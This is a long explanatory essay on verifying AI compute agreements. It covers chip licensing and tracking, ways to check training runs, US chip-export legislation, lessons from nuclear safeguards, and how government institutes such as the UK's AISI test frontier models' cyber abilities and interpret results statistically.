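Locating a smuggled chip doesn't stop its owner from using it, but offline licensing is meant to. Each chip would need a licence, a small signed file that permits a fixed amount of computing. The chip would check the signature, count down the permitted amount as it worked, and stop or slow down when the allowance ran out. The owner could load the next licence by hand, so the scheme would work without an internet connection. The issuer could refuse to renew a stolen chip's licence wherever the chip was, but it would not learn what licensed owners were computing.

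Verification is difficult because the chip's owner has physical access to it and can attack it for as long as they like. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) groups the possible weaknesses into categories that include flaws in the licence check, reuse of old licences and physical tampering. Some of the attacks need only laboratory tools that anyone can buy. The paper recommends judging each design against a particular kind of attacker instead of calling it "tamper-proof", since a design that is good enough against a company with a reputation to protect could be too weak against a state.

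Petrie and colleagues' flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would add a secure processor to each AI chip and seal the two in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could then enforce or prove compliance with different rules as governments agreed on them. For example, it could measure its distance from a landmark and report only that it was in a permitted area. Early versions may have to trade security against the complexity of the rules they support, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). The full version would mostly require new chips, and older ones would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

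Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, says he will introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences for operating advanced chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

### Checking what chips have computed

In most schemes, a developer first declares each large training run to a verifier, including the model, data, code and chips. The verifier then has to establish whether the run happened as described and whether the chips did anything else.

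Shavit set out an early plan in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory for an inspector to retrieve later. The developer would keep records showing which training run produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain to prevent anyone from gathering a large stock of untracked chips.

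An inspector would examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to match each weight snapshot on them to a declared run. Rerunning a short stretch of that run would show whether the earlier weights lead to the later ones. If an undeclared run occupied a tenth of a company's chips and left snapshots on all of them, a random sample of 30 would detect it 96% of the time, but only 3% of the time if the run used one chip in a thousand. The method therefore suits rules on very large runs. It also depends on a way to prove that particular training produced particular weights, which Shavit identified as a research problem.

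Recomputation has to allow some tolerance, because chips round numbers and the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version for customers who pay a company to adapt or run a model. The company divides the work into blocks and records a hash of the data at their boundaries. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The customer then recomputes chosen blocks inside a protected environment. Matching hashes show that nobody changed the records, and results within the tolerance show that the company did the calculation correctly. A wider tolerance causes fewer false alarms but makes cheating harder to detect.

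Recomputing a declared block can't reveal work the company left out of its records. To help detect such work, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that fingerprints all traffic entering and leaving a cluster. The verifier later picks a fingerprint, and the operator has to find the matching inputs and rerun the work to reproduce it. After enough successful checks, the verifier can infer that the cluster had no spare time for hidden work. The designers have to decide how much traffic each fingerprint covers. One fingerprint for a whole month would be easy to store, but checking it would take a month of recomputation.

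Power meters are simpler, since inspectors can install them outside the machines. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines an operator who cannot fake the reading but controls everything else, including the number formats and the chips' clock speeds. If the operator declares work that would use 10 MW but finds a way to do it with 7 MW, the other 3 MW can power undeclared computation while the meter still shows the expected 10 MW. The paper also has to assume that the declared work ran, which a meter cannot confirm.

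Zero-knowledge proofs offer a different kind of assurance. They let a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced an output, that each step of a training run used the stated data and weights, and that training had some property, such as adding the promised amount of noise to protect privacy. These proofs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems need hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. It proposes that the developer instead commit to a record of the calculation and then reveal a few randomly chosen parts of it. This takes much less computation, but the assurance is statistical because only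 those parts are checked.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | A large undeclared training run on tracked chips | Small runs, and chips outside the registry | A design, which needs secure chip software |
| Recomputing a sample | False records of declared work | Work that nobody recorded | Research protocols |
| Fingerprinting network traffic | Traffic that declared work cannot explain | Clusters the inspectors don't know about | A research design |
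| Power metering | More power use than the declared work needs | Hidden work that fits within the expected power | Meters are common, but the readings prove little alone |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A false claim about a particular calculation | Any calculation the developer leaves out | Too slow for routine use with large models |
| Inspectors and whistleblowers | Hidden equipment and false records | Well-staged sites, and secrets that few people know | Established for export controls, not for training rules |

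Because each method misses something, researchers now combine them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and the others use separate devices, such as network taps and sensors, or depend on people, such as whistleblowers. The on-chip layer gives the clearest view of what the chips do, but governments may have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. With several layers in place, anyone cheating would have to get past all of them at once.

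None of the devices helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on one analysis, which found that investigators could detect a secret facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. The paper notes that this doesn't establish the smallest site they could find, and that deliberate concealment has received too little research. Smaller sites matter because one with the equivalent of 2,000 H100s, running at full speed, could reach the EU's compute threshold in about two months.

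*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers a ban on certain research, which would be even harder to verify. Inspectors could monitor the compute that researchers need to test their ideas and the few people who can advance the frontier. But AI systems may soon do much of the research, which would make monitoring those people less useful.

### From threat model to policy paper

A typical project starts with a threat model, a description of who might cheat and what they can do. IAPS's 2024 paper uses three classes of attacker: a company that spends little and fears discovery, one that spends heavily but still wants to stay hidden, and a state that doesn't mind if others notice. GPS might be adequate against the first but not the others. Without a threat model, a team can end up building something that doesn't stop anyone who would actually try to cheat.

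The next step is to build a prototype, such as the location check on the H100. Outsiders should then try to break it, because a prototype that works for its designers may still fail under a deliberate attack. For example, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course, and the ship's instruments didn't detect the attack.

The cost estimate covers servers, software and the staff who follow up suspicious results. The last step is to write a paper that officials can act on. Avellar and Grunewald set out implementation steps for each of their ten methods, and say whether BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could carry them out. They favour methods that private companies can help with because they doubt BIS has enough money or staff, even if Congress grants the $450 million the administration requested for 2027.

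Few people have all the skills this work requires. Hardware security specialists study how someone might extract a key from a chip. Cryptographers design the signatures and proofs. Embedded-systems engineers write the software that runs on the chip and try not to slow it down. Machine learning engineers work out how closely a recomputed training step should match the original, and what a hidden cluster could train. Location checks also require people who understand how internet traffic travels.

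IAPS, RAND, CSET and MIRI publish this research, and Nvidia builds its own location tools. Anchuri's co-authors work at universities in New York and Estonia and at the company Offchain Labs. Some researchers move between engineering and policy. Petrie, for example, has worked on FlexHEGs, catalogued attacks on chip off-switches, and commented publicly on chip tracking as a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

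### Bills in Congress and a letter from AI company staff

Demand for location checks comes mainly from the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The original Senate text gave companies 180 days to add location checks to exported chips, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a revised version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that delay checks are only one of about four permitted options, and that another is "periodic" inspection. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move equipment beforehand.

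Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (2026) that congressional leaders had agreed in early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In May, the Senate had already voted for the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who report export violations. These measures would create work on location, inspections and investigation, but none on checking training runs.

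Demand for that kind of verification comes from people who want to be able to slow AI development. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for tools to pace it. A company or government that slows down will want to know that its rivals have done the same. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that agree to pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats could catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement can hold for up to 18.9 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to 31.8 months. The figures depend on assumed values, but they show why someone who wants a longer pause would pay for cheaper verification. However, the letter doesn't fund any jobs,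 and no government has yet agreed to a pause that would need inspectors.

### Objections to chip tracking

Chipmakers first argued that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens the industry's argument further but doesn't settle the matter, because it is easier to make software that works for cooperative customers than a check that can withstand a smuggler.

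The schedule is also in dispute. Transformer reports that major changes to chip designs usually take two to three years, but that Petrie found in Nvidia's own documentation that its processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS has estimated that a software-based system could take as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two to four years for delay checks. The estimates may differ partly because they cover different work, since writing software for one company's chips is a smaller job than building a worldwide network of secure landmarks.

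The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that mandatory location checks would create vulnerabilities in the systems that rely on the chips, including those of US allies, and Nvidia has campaigned against "backdoors" and "kill switches". In reply, the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill forbids such features, but the passage it quotes says only that the act must not be read as *requiring* a kill switch. A location check that only answers a landmark's message gives an attacker less to exploit than a remote off-switch would, but any new code in a chip can contain mistakes. Independent testing before deployment would address these security concerns better than the wording of the bill.

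Others doubt that tracking would catch determined smugglers, since owners can interfere with the delay. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* replies that slowing a chip's responses makes the area where it could be suspiciously large, which officials can then investigate. This works only if BIS has people to follow up the alerts, and it works less well if chips that haven't been smuggled often respond slowly, as the IAPS experiments suggest. Chips in data centres with no outside connection cannot respond at all, and for those the CAIS Action Fund points to on-site audits.

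Who runs the system also matters. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to Nvidia, which profits from selling the chips it would report as missing. To avoid this conflict of interest, Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers. They would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after it changes hands. If Congress passes the act, Commerce Department officials will have to decide both points, and they will need engineers who can judge whether a proposed system would resist tampering by its operator as well as by smugglers.

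## Bringing arms control and nuclear security experience to AI

Engineers are still building prototypes for verifying AI chips, but inspectors have checked nuclear facilities for more than half a century. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the largest inspection system, called safeguards, to confirm that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has agreed to safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other's missile sites under separate treaties.

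In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no harder than those governments had already managed in nuclear arms control. This preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to inspect chips and setting up a limited verification system that can grow later. Nuclear specialists could help with both, but some of their skills suit AI much better than others.

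### What inspectors and negotiators know how to do

Safeguards start with a declaration, in which a country reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Even a false declaration is useful, because the country then has to keep a detailed story consistent. Syria, for example, told the IAEA that it had bought barite, a dense mineral, to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms. The shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria cancelled the remaining deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor. An analyst could similarly check an AI developer's declared chips against purchase records and electricity use.

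Nuclear inspectors check a plant's material accounts by counting items, weighing them and sending samples to laboratories. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium, which plants often handle as powders and solutions that nobody can measure exactly. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests a confidential inventory of each data centre's chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the authority to demand one.

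Much on-site inspection work is simple. Inspectors use tape measures, tip cans to test their weight, and choose items at random so that nobody can predict what they will check. They also compare a plant with its floor plans during and after construction. An inspector with this training might notice that a data centre has far more cooling than its declared chips need, though they would first have to learn how much cooling is normal.

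With seals and cameras, inspectors need to make fewer visits. If the seal on a container of plutonium is intact, the inspector can rely on the last count. Seals would also work for chips in a warehouse, but less well for chips in use, because a rack of chips behind an intact seal can still train a forbidden model.

Some measurements confirm one fact without revealing others. In *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, a podcast episode from the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, described an X-ray scanner that checked missiles leaving Soviet factories under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He said it measured each missile's diameter, which showed whether the treaty banned the missile without revealing the secret parts of its design. Cryptographic fingerprints could hide a developer's data in a similar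 way, but it is harder to find an equivalent of the diameter for AI. A training run's total compute is easy to state, but it doesn't show whether the model can write malicious code.

Negotiators also have to agree what each side may see. The United States and Russia escorted each other's inspectors, checked their equipment and put soft covers over warheads. When other countries feared that safeguards would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, the nuclear-weapon states volunteered their commercial plants for inspection. Negotiators sometimes accept measures for purely political reasons. The 2010 New START treaty kept an exchange of missile test data because some senators insisted on it, though the chief US negotiator thought it unnecessary. Experience in negotiating access probably transfers best to AI, since AI companies would also worry about inspectors learning their trade secrets.

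### A significant quantity of chips

IAEA inspectors plan around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone could make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. This figure determines how accurately material has to be accounted for. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 8 kg could disappear within the measurement error.

An AI counterpart might be the number of chips needed for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level above which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100, and the run achieves 40% of that:

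chips = 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × seconds available)

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs about 32,000 chips. Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, is therefore 9 to 50 significant quantities. These chips are probably spread among many owners, and someone would have to gather and connect 32,000 of them to train one model. But an inspector with accounts this uncertain could not tell whether enough chips were missing for one large run or for dozens.

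The number of chips also depends on how long the developer is willing to wait and how good its training methods are. The last column of the table assumes that better methods let a developer reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute.

| Time available | Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips after a tenfold improvement in methods |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 9,600 |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 3,200 |
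| 1 year | 7,900 | 790 |

One analysis found that investigators could detect 10,000 chips at a secret site, but a developer willing to take longer would need fewer. After the tenfold improvement, it would need only about as many chips as BIS's November rule lets a Chinese company rent in one data centre without a licence. The IAEA has kept its 8 kg figure for decades because physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs. An AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its figure as methods improved, and start tracking chips it had previously ignored.

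AI chips differ from nuclear material in other ways too. A few kilograms of undeclared plutonium are strong evidence of wrongdoing, but companies use 32,000 chips for chatbots or weather forecasts. Nuclear material also leaves traces. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles in samples from three suspected sites in Iran, and Iran struggled to explain them. Heat and power use can help investigators find a data centre, but a finished training run leaves no similar residue for them to sample.

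A trained model is also a file that its owner can copy and move to another country. Inspectors who count chips can limit how many copies run at once, but they can't get the model back. They may also have little time to act. In nuclear policy, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Brundage suggests in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the equivalent for AI could conceivably be hours, minutes or even seconds for some changes, though the most dangerous activities may take months. Yearly inspections would be useless against the fastest changes.

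### How well nuclear verification has worked

As far as is publicly known, no country has acquired nuclear weapons while it was a party to the NPT. Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued them while parties. One of these, North Korea, shows that verification can expose a violation without stopping it. IAEA inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it declared, but the diplomacy that followed failed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty before it built a bomb.

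The original safeguards concentrated on declared facilities, which was a serious weakness. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones that the IAEA failed to notice. After Iraq came close to a bomb, governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to many more places. No country is known to have built a secret plant for making nuclear fuel or bomb material while under the protocol, but few have tried, so it is almost untested. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the discovery of Iran's undeclared enrichment plants as evidence that IAEA monitoring works, and proposes a similar regime for compute. Baker's account is more critical and probably the better guide, since it separates the original safeguards from the stronger version.

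For AI, this history suggests that rules limited to declared data centres would miss the worst violations. It also suggests that weak rules can be strengthened later, because the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps. AI is advancing too quickly for governments to count on having that long.

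### Does the analogy mislead?

Some of the sceptics come from the nuclear field. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, which a nonproliferation research centre republished, accepts that safeguards give confidence about nuclear material but doubts that the IAEA model suits AI. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) gives the most often cited reason, that AI is essentially software. It argues that safeguards would fail because nobody can contain something so intangible, especially when developers publish their models. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn object that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is too different from nuclear technology for the comparison to guide policy.

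The usual reply to the first objection is that training a large model still takes physical chips. Janet Egan of CNAS added, on the same podcast as Fist, that a few companies control the supply of those chips. This answers Chatham House's objection for very large training runs, but not for models whose weights anyone can download. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, from the Käte Hamburger Kolleg, a German research centre, responds to the complaint that AI has no clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. It argues that nuclear technology didn't have one either, and that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line was.

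*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies to the further objections that governments don't agree about the risks of frontier AI and that the IAEA has failed. It says that leading countries already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that most assessments consider the IAEA a success. The first reply is weaker, because governments can share a worry without accepting inspections. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes the IAEA analogy more precisely. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and an AI agency would lack the evidence that makes the IAEA work unless it had something comparable to measure.

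Krawec avoids the argument about institutions by assessing 24 IAEA tools individually. Of the three she discusses in detail, she rates an open-source database as the most feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, trade announcements and scientific papers twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries they cover. Researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. She gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting, which would extend the system cards (safety and capability reports) that developers already publish. The ratings are one person's judgement, and the most feasible tools give the least assurance because they rely on information that someone hiding a training run would not disclose.

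### People and institutes that have made the move

Few moves into AI verification are on record, and Krawec's is the clearest. She studied nonproliferation at King's College London, and Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Meet the People of IAEA Safeguards* describes an internship at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, just before she joined the IAEA. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Christina Krawec*, she has also worked for the US Defense Department and Google, and now runs a consultancy that analyses open sources and satellite images. A fellowship with mentors supported her paper on AI, for which she had to find counterparts in model development and computing hardware for each nuclear tool.

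Others have moved into related work. In *IGCC Postdoc Emily Kim Talks AI and Tech Governance*, Kim (2025) describes going from a master's dissertation on nuclear nonproliferation to a doctorate in public policy and then research on AI governance. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists profiles a researcher who went from nuclear cyberdefence to IAPS, and then to advising the UN's disarmament office on military AI. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, Douglas Shaw had a career in arms control and nuclear policy before leading a study there of how AI affects nuclear security. NTI has since opened a wider programme on AI and emerging technology under Dimitri Kusnezov, introduced in *Announcing FutureSafe*.

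Nuclear experts can move into military AI and nuclear stability more easily than into chip verification, because they already know half the material. None of these profiles describes a former chemical weapons inspector, although chemical inspectors routinely visit commercial plants that make ordinary products, which is arguably closer to visiting a data centre than nuclear inspection is. Nobody appears to have counted how many people have moved from arms control or nuclear security to AI, and those who did so quietly would be hard to find.

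AI specialists can also learn the formal methods of nuclear verification from published sources. Baker learned about the subject mainly from a textbook and the treaties, and later co-wrote the proposal for six layers of AI verification. But Baker found no detailed public account of the informal negotiations over how to carry out inspections, so former inspectors and negotiators are most useful for what they know about those negotiations. To apply that knowledge to AI, they need to understand how training differs from inference, why a cluster's links matter, and what a cryptographic signature does and doesn't prove.

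Jones (2025) urges nuclear experts to get involved in AI safety, even though the nuclear model does not fit AI exactly. His article for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, is titled *From nuclear stability to AI safety*. He suggests that they help AI companies improve their policies on catastrophic risks and invite company staff to informal diplomatic meetings. They can start on both without first becoming chip engineers.

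### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China have begun official talks on AI, but the public accounts don't mention inspections. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would hold a first meeting by November. "Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred word for AI. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two governments to share good practice in testing models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

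Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi took the more general position that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to check either of these commitments, because a software change could remove the human from a decision after they leave.

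Proposals for an international monitoring body go much further. One option in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* is an agency that monitors companies and computing clusters, possibly with its own inspectors. Another is a body that certifies whether each country regulates AI adequately. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists what such a regime could confirm, including a model's training compute, its parameter count and whether the developer completed safety tests. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements, suggests that a global body could give the leading AI powers permanent seats or extra votes.

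None of this is likely soon. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any form of "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of his meeting with Xi, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

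The immediate demand is for a few negotiators and advisers rather than a corps of inspectors. They have to define a "serious incident", decide how quickly each side must report one, and work out how to discuss tests without teaching the other side how to build a more dangerous model. Arms control has a precedent for a channel to report incidents, and people who have run such a channel know which messages get misread. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notifications about missile launches and other matters.

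Demand for inspectors depends on governments paying for verification before they agree on rules. Egan argues that they should, so that the technology is ready when they reach a consensus. Governments already do something similar for nuclear testing. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, but governments spend roughly $100 million a year on a network of about 300 monitoring stations, which has detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Governments had already written and signed that treaty, however, while researchers working on AI verification would be preparing for an agreement that governments have not yet negotiated.

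## Testing AI models for governments

Several governments employ people to test AI models. The two main testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of the US Commerce Department. Both test frontier models, often before release, for abilities that could endanger the public, such as hacking computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, are an example of this work.

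### From a decision to a set of tasks

Testers need to know which decision their results will inform. AISI can't stop a company from releasing a model, so its cyber tests mainly help the government prepare for attacks that use AI. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which publishes security advice for businesses. For this work, officials need to know what an attacker could do with the model. If they were deciding whether to block a release, they would also need to know how well the developer's safeguards would stop that attacker.

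Testers next set out the threat model, as in work on chip verification. In the Mythos Preview tests, the attacker already has access to a small, poorly defended company network and directs the model to carry out the rest of the attack. Real attacks of this kind involve dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks. Testers therefore have to measure whether a model can carry out a long sequence of steps, as well as whether it has each skill.

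The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses both capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag", so a program can score the attempt. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

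A second range, "Cooling Tower", shows how task design can hide a model's ability. AISI built it to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial systems. Testers can reduce this problem by starting some attempts partway through the range.

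Tasks also go out of date quickly. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges before April 2025, and about a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. AISI is now building cyber ranges with active defenders, partly because undefended ones will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

### Drawing out a model's best performance

A model's failure on a test doesn't show that it is safe, so testers try to get the best performance out of it, a process called elicitation. This includes writing clear instructions, allowing several attempts and building a good scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and act on the results. Testers may also need a version of the model without its safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

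Results also depend on the token budget, which limits how much work a model can do by capping the tokens, or fragments of text, it can read and write. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. For its suite of shorter tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that this understates what models can do but keeps results comparable over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle.

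The low budget suits researchers tracking a trend, while the high one helps officials learn what a well-funded attacker could do. If a report gives only a success rate and not the budget, officials can't tell which purpose the result suits.

### Comparing models with people

A human baseline helps officials judge how hard a task is. AISI estimates how long a cyber expert would take to complete each short task. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. From the models' success rates, it then estimates the length of task that each model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, the estimate was 16 minutes. This assumes that the model has 2.5 million tokens and that the tasks are similar to those in the suite.

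The estimates are least reliable for the most capable models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few experts have been available for timed attempts. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite can't measure how much further the model's abilities extend.

The right baseline also depends on the threat. In cybersecurity, officials may want to know whether a model can replace an expert. In biology, they may care more about whether it helps novices do things they otherwise couldn't. To measure this, a tester could randomly assign some novices to use the model and others to use only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills.

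### What ten attempts can show

The first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development, which succeeded in 6 of 10. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts is:

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

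Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. A 95% interval contains the values of *p* that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower end is the value of *p* that gives a model a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times, and the upper end is the value that gives it a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or fewer times.

| Result on the range | Observed success rate | 95% interval |
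|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint: 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Newer checkpoint: 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| A model that always fails: 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |

An official can conclude that both checkpoints can take over this network without human help, since one success is enough to show that. The exact rate may not matter much to an attacker who can keep trying. Even at 7% per attempt, ten independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. But on a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

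Ten attempts with each checkpoint aren't enough on their own to show that the newer one is better. If the two were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. Testers would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that could use 8.4 billion tokens. The newer checkpoint is probably stronger, though, because it also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

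The last row of the table shows that a model that fails all ten attempts could still succeed almost a third of the time, so a reassuring result can be misleading. Counting completed steps gives more information from the same attempts. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that comparison. But some steps are harder than others, so completing 22 steps isn't necessarily two-thirds of the way to a successful attack.

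The intervals also cover only chance variation between the model's attempts on this one range. Another company's network might be easier or harder, and AISI had only two ranges. For its suite of short tasks, AISI uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples both the tasks and the attempts and recalculates the result each time. The spread of results then reflects which tasks AISI happened to write as well as the variation between attempts.

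AISI's cyber ranges have no active defenders and don't penalise a model for actions that would set off an alarm. An official therefore can't conclude from the results that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended bank. The results do support AISI's advice that small organisations install security updates, control access and keep logs.

### What officials need beyond a benchmark

Researchers use benchmarks mainly to compare models, but an official who uses a test result to warn an industry or delay a release has to defend it, possibly against a company with far more engineers than the government. Someone else should therefore be able to repeat the test. The record needs to include the exact checkpoint, the token budget, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the rule for scoring them. The name "Mythos Preview" would not be enough, because two checkpoints with that name performed differently.

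If testers publish their tasks, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the results will then mean little. Testers can instead share tasks privately with another government and publish the software that runs them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software.

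Testers also need to agree with the company in advance on which checkpoint they will receive, whether its safeguards will be off, how long they will have and what they may publish. If they have only a few days, they may have to choose between testing more threats and making more attempts at each.

Finally, someone has to decide beforehand which result would lead to action. Suppose ministers planned to seek restrictions on any model that could complete The Last Ones at least 20% of the time. The newer checkpoint would meet this condition, since its whole interval is above 20%. The older one's interval runs from 7% to 65%, so ten attempts are too few to tell whether it does, and the ministers would need a rule for uncertain cases. They could pay for more attempts or treat the model as dangerous until tests showed otherwise. An evaluation scientist can explain the consequences of each option,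 but how much risk to accept is a political choice.

### AISI and CAISSI compared

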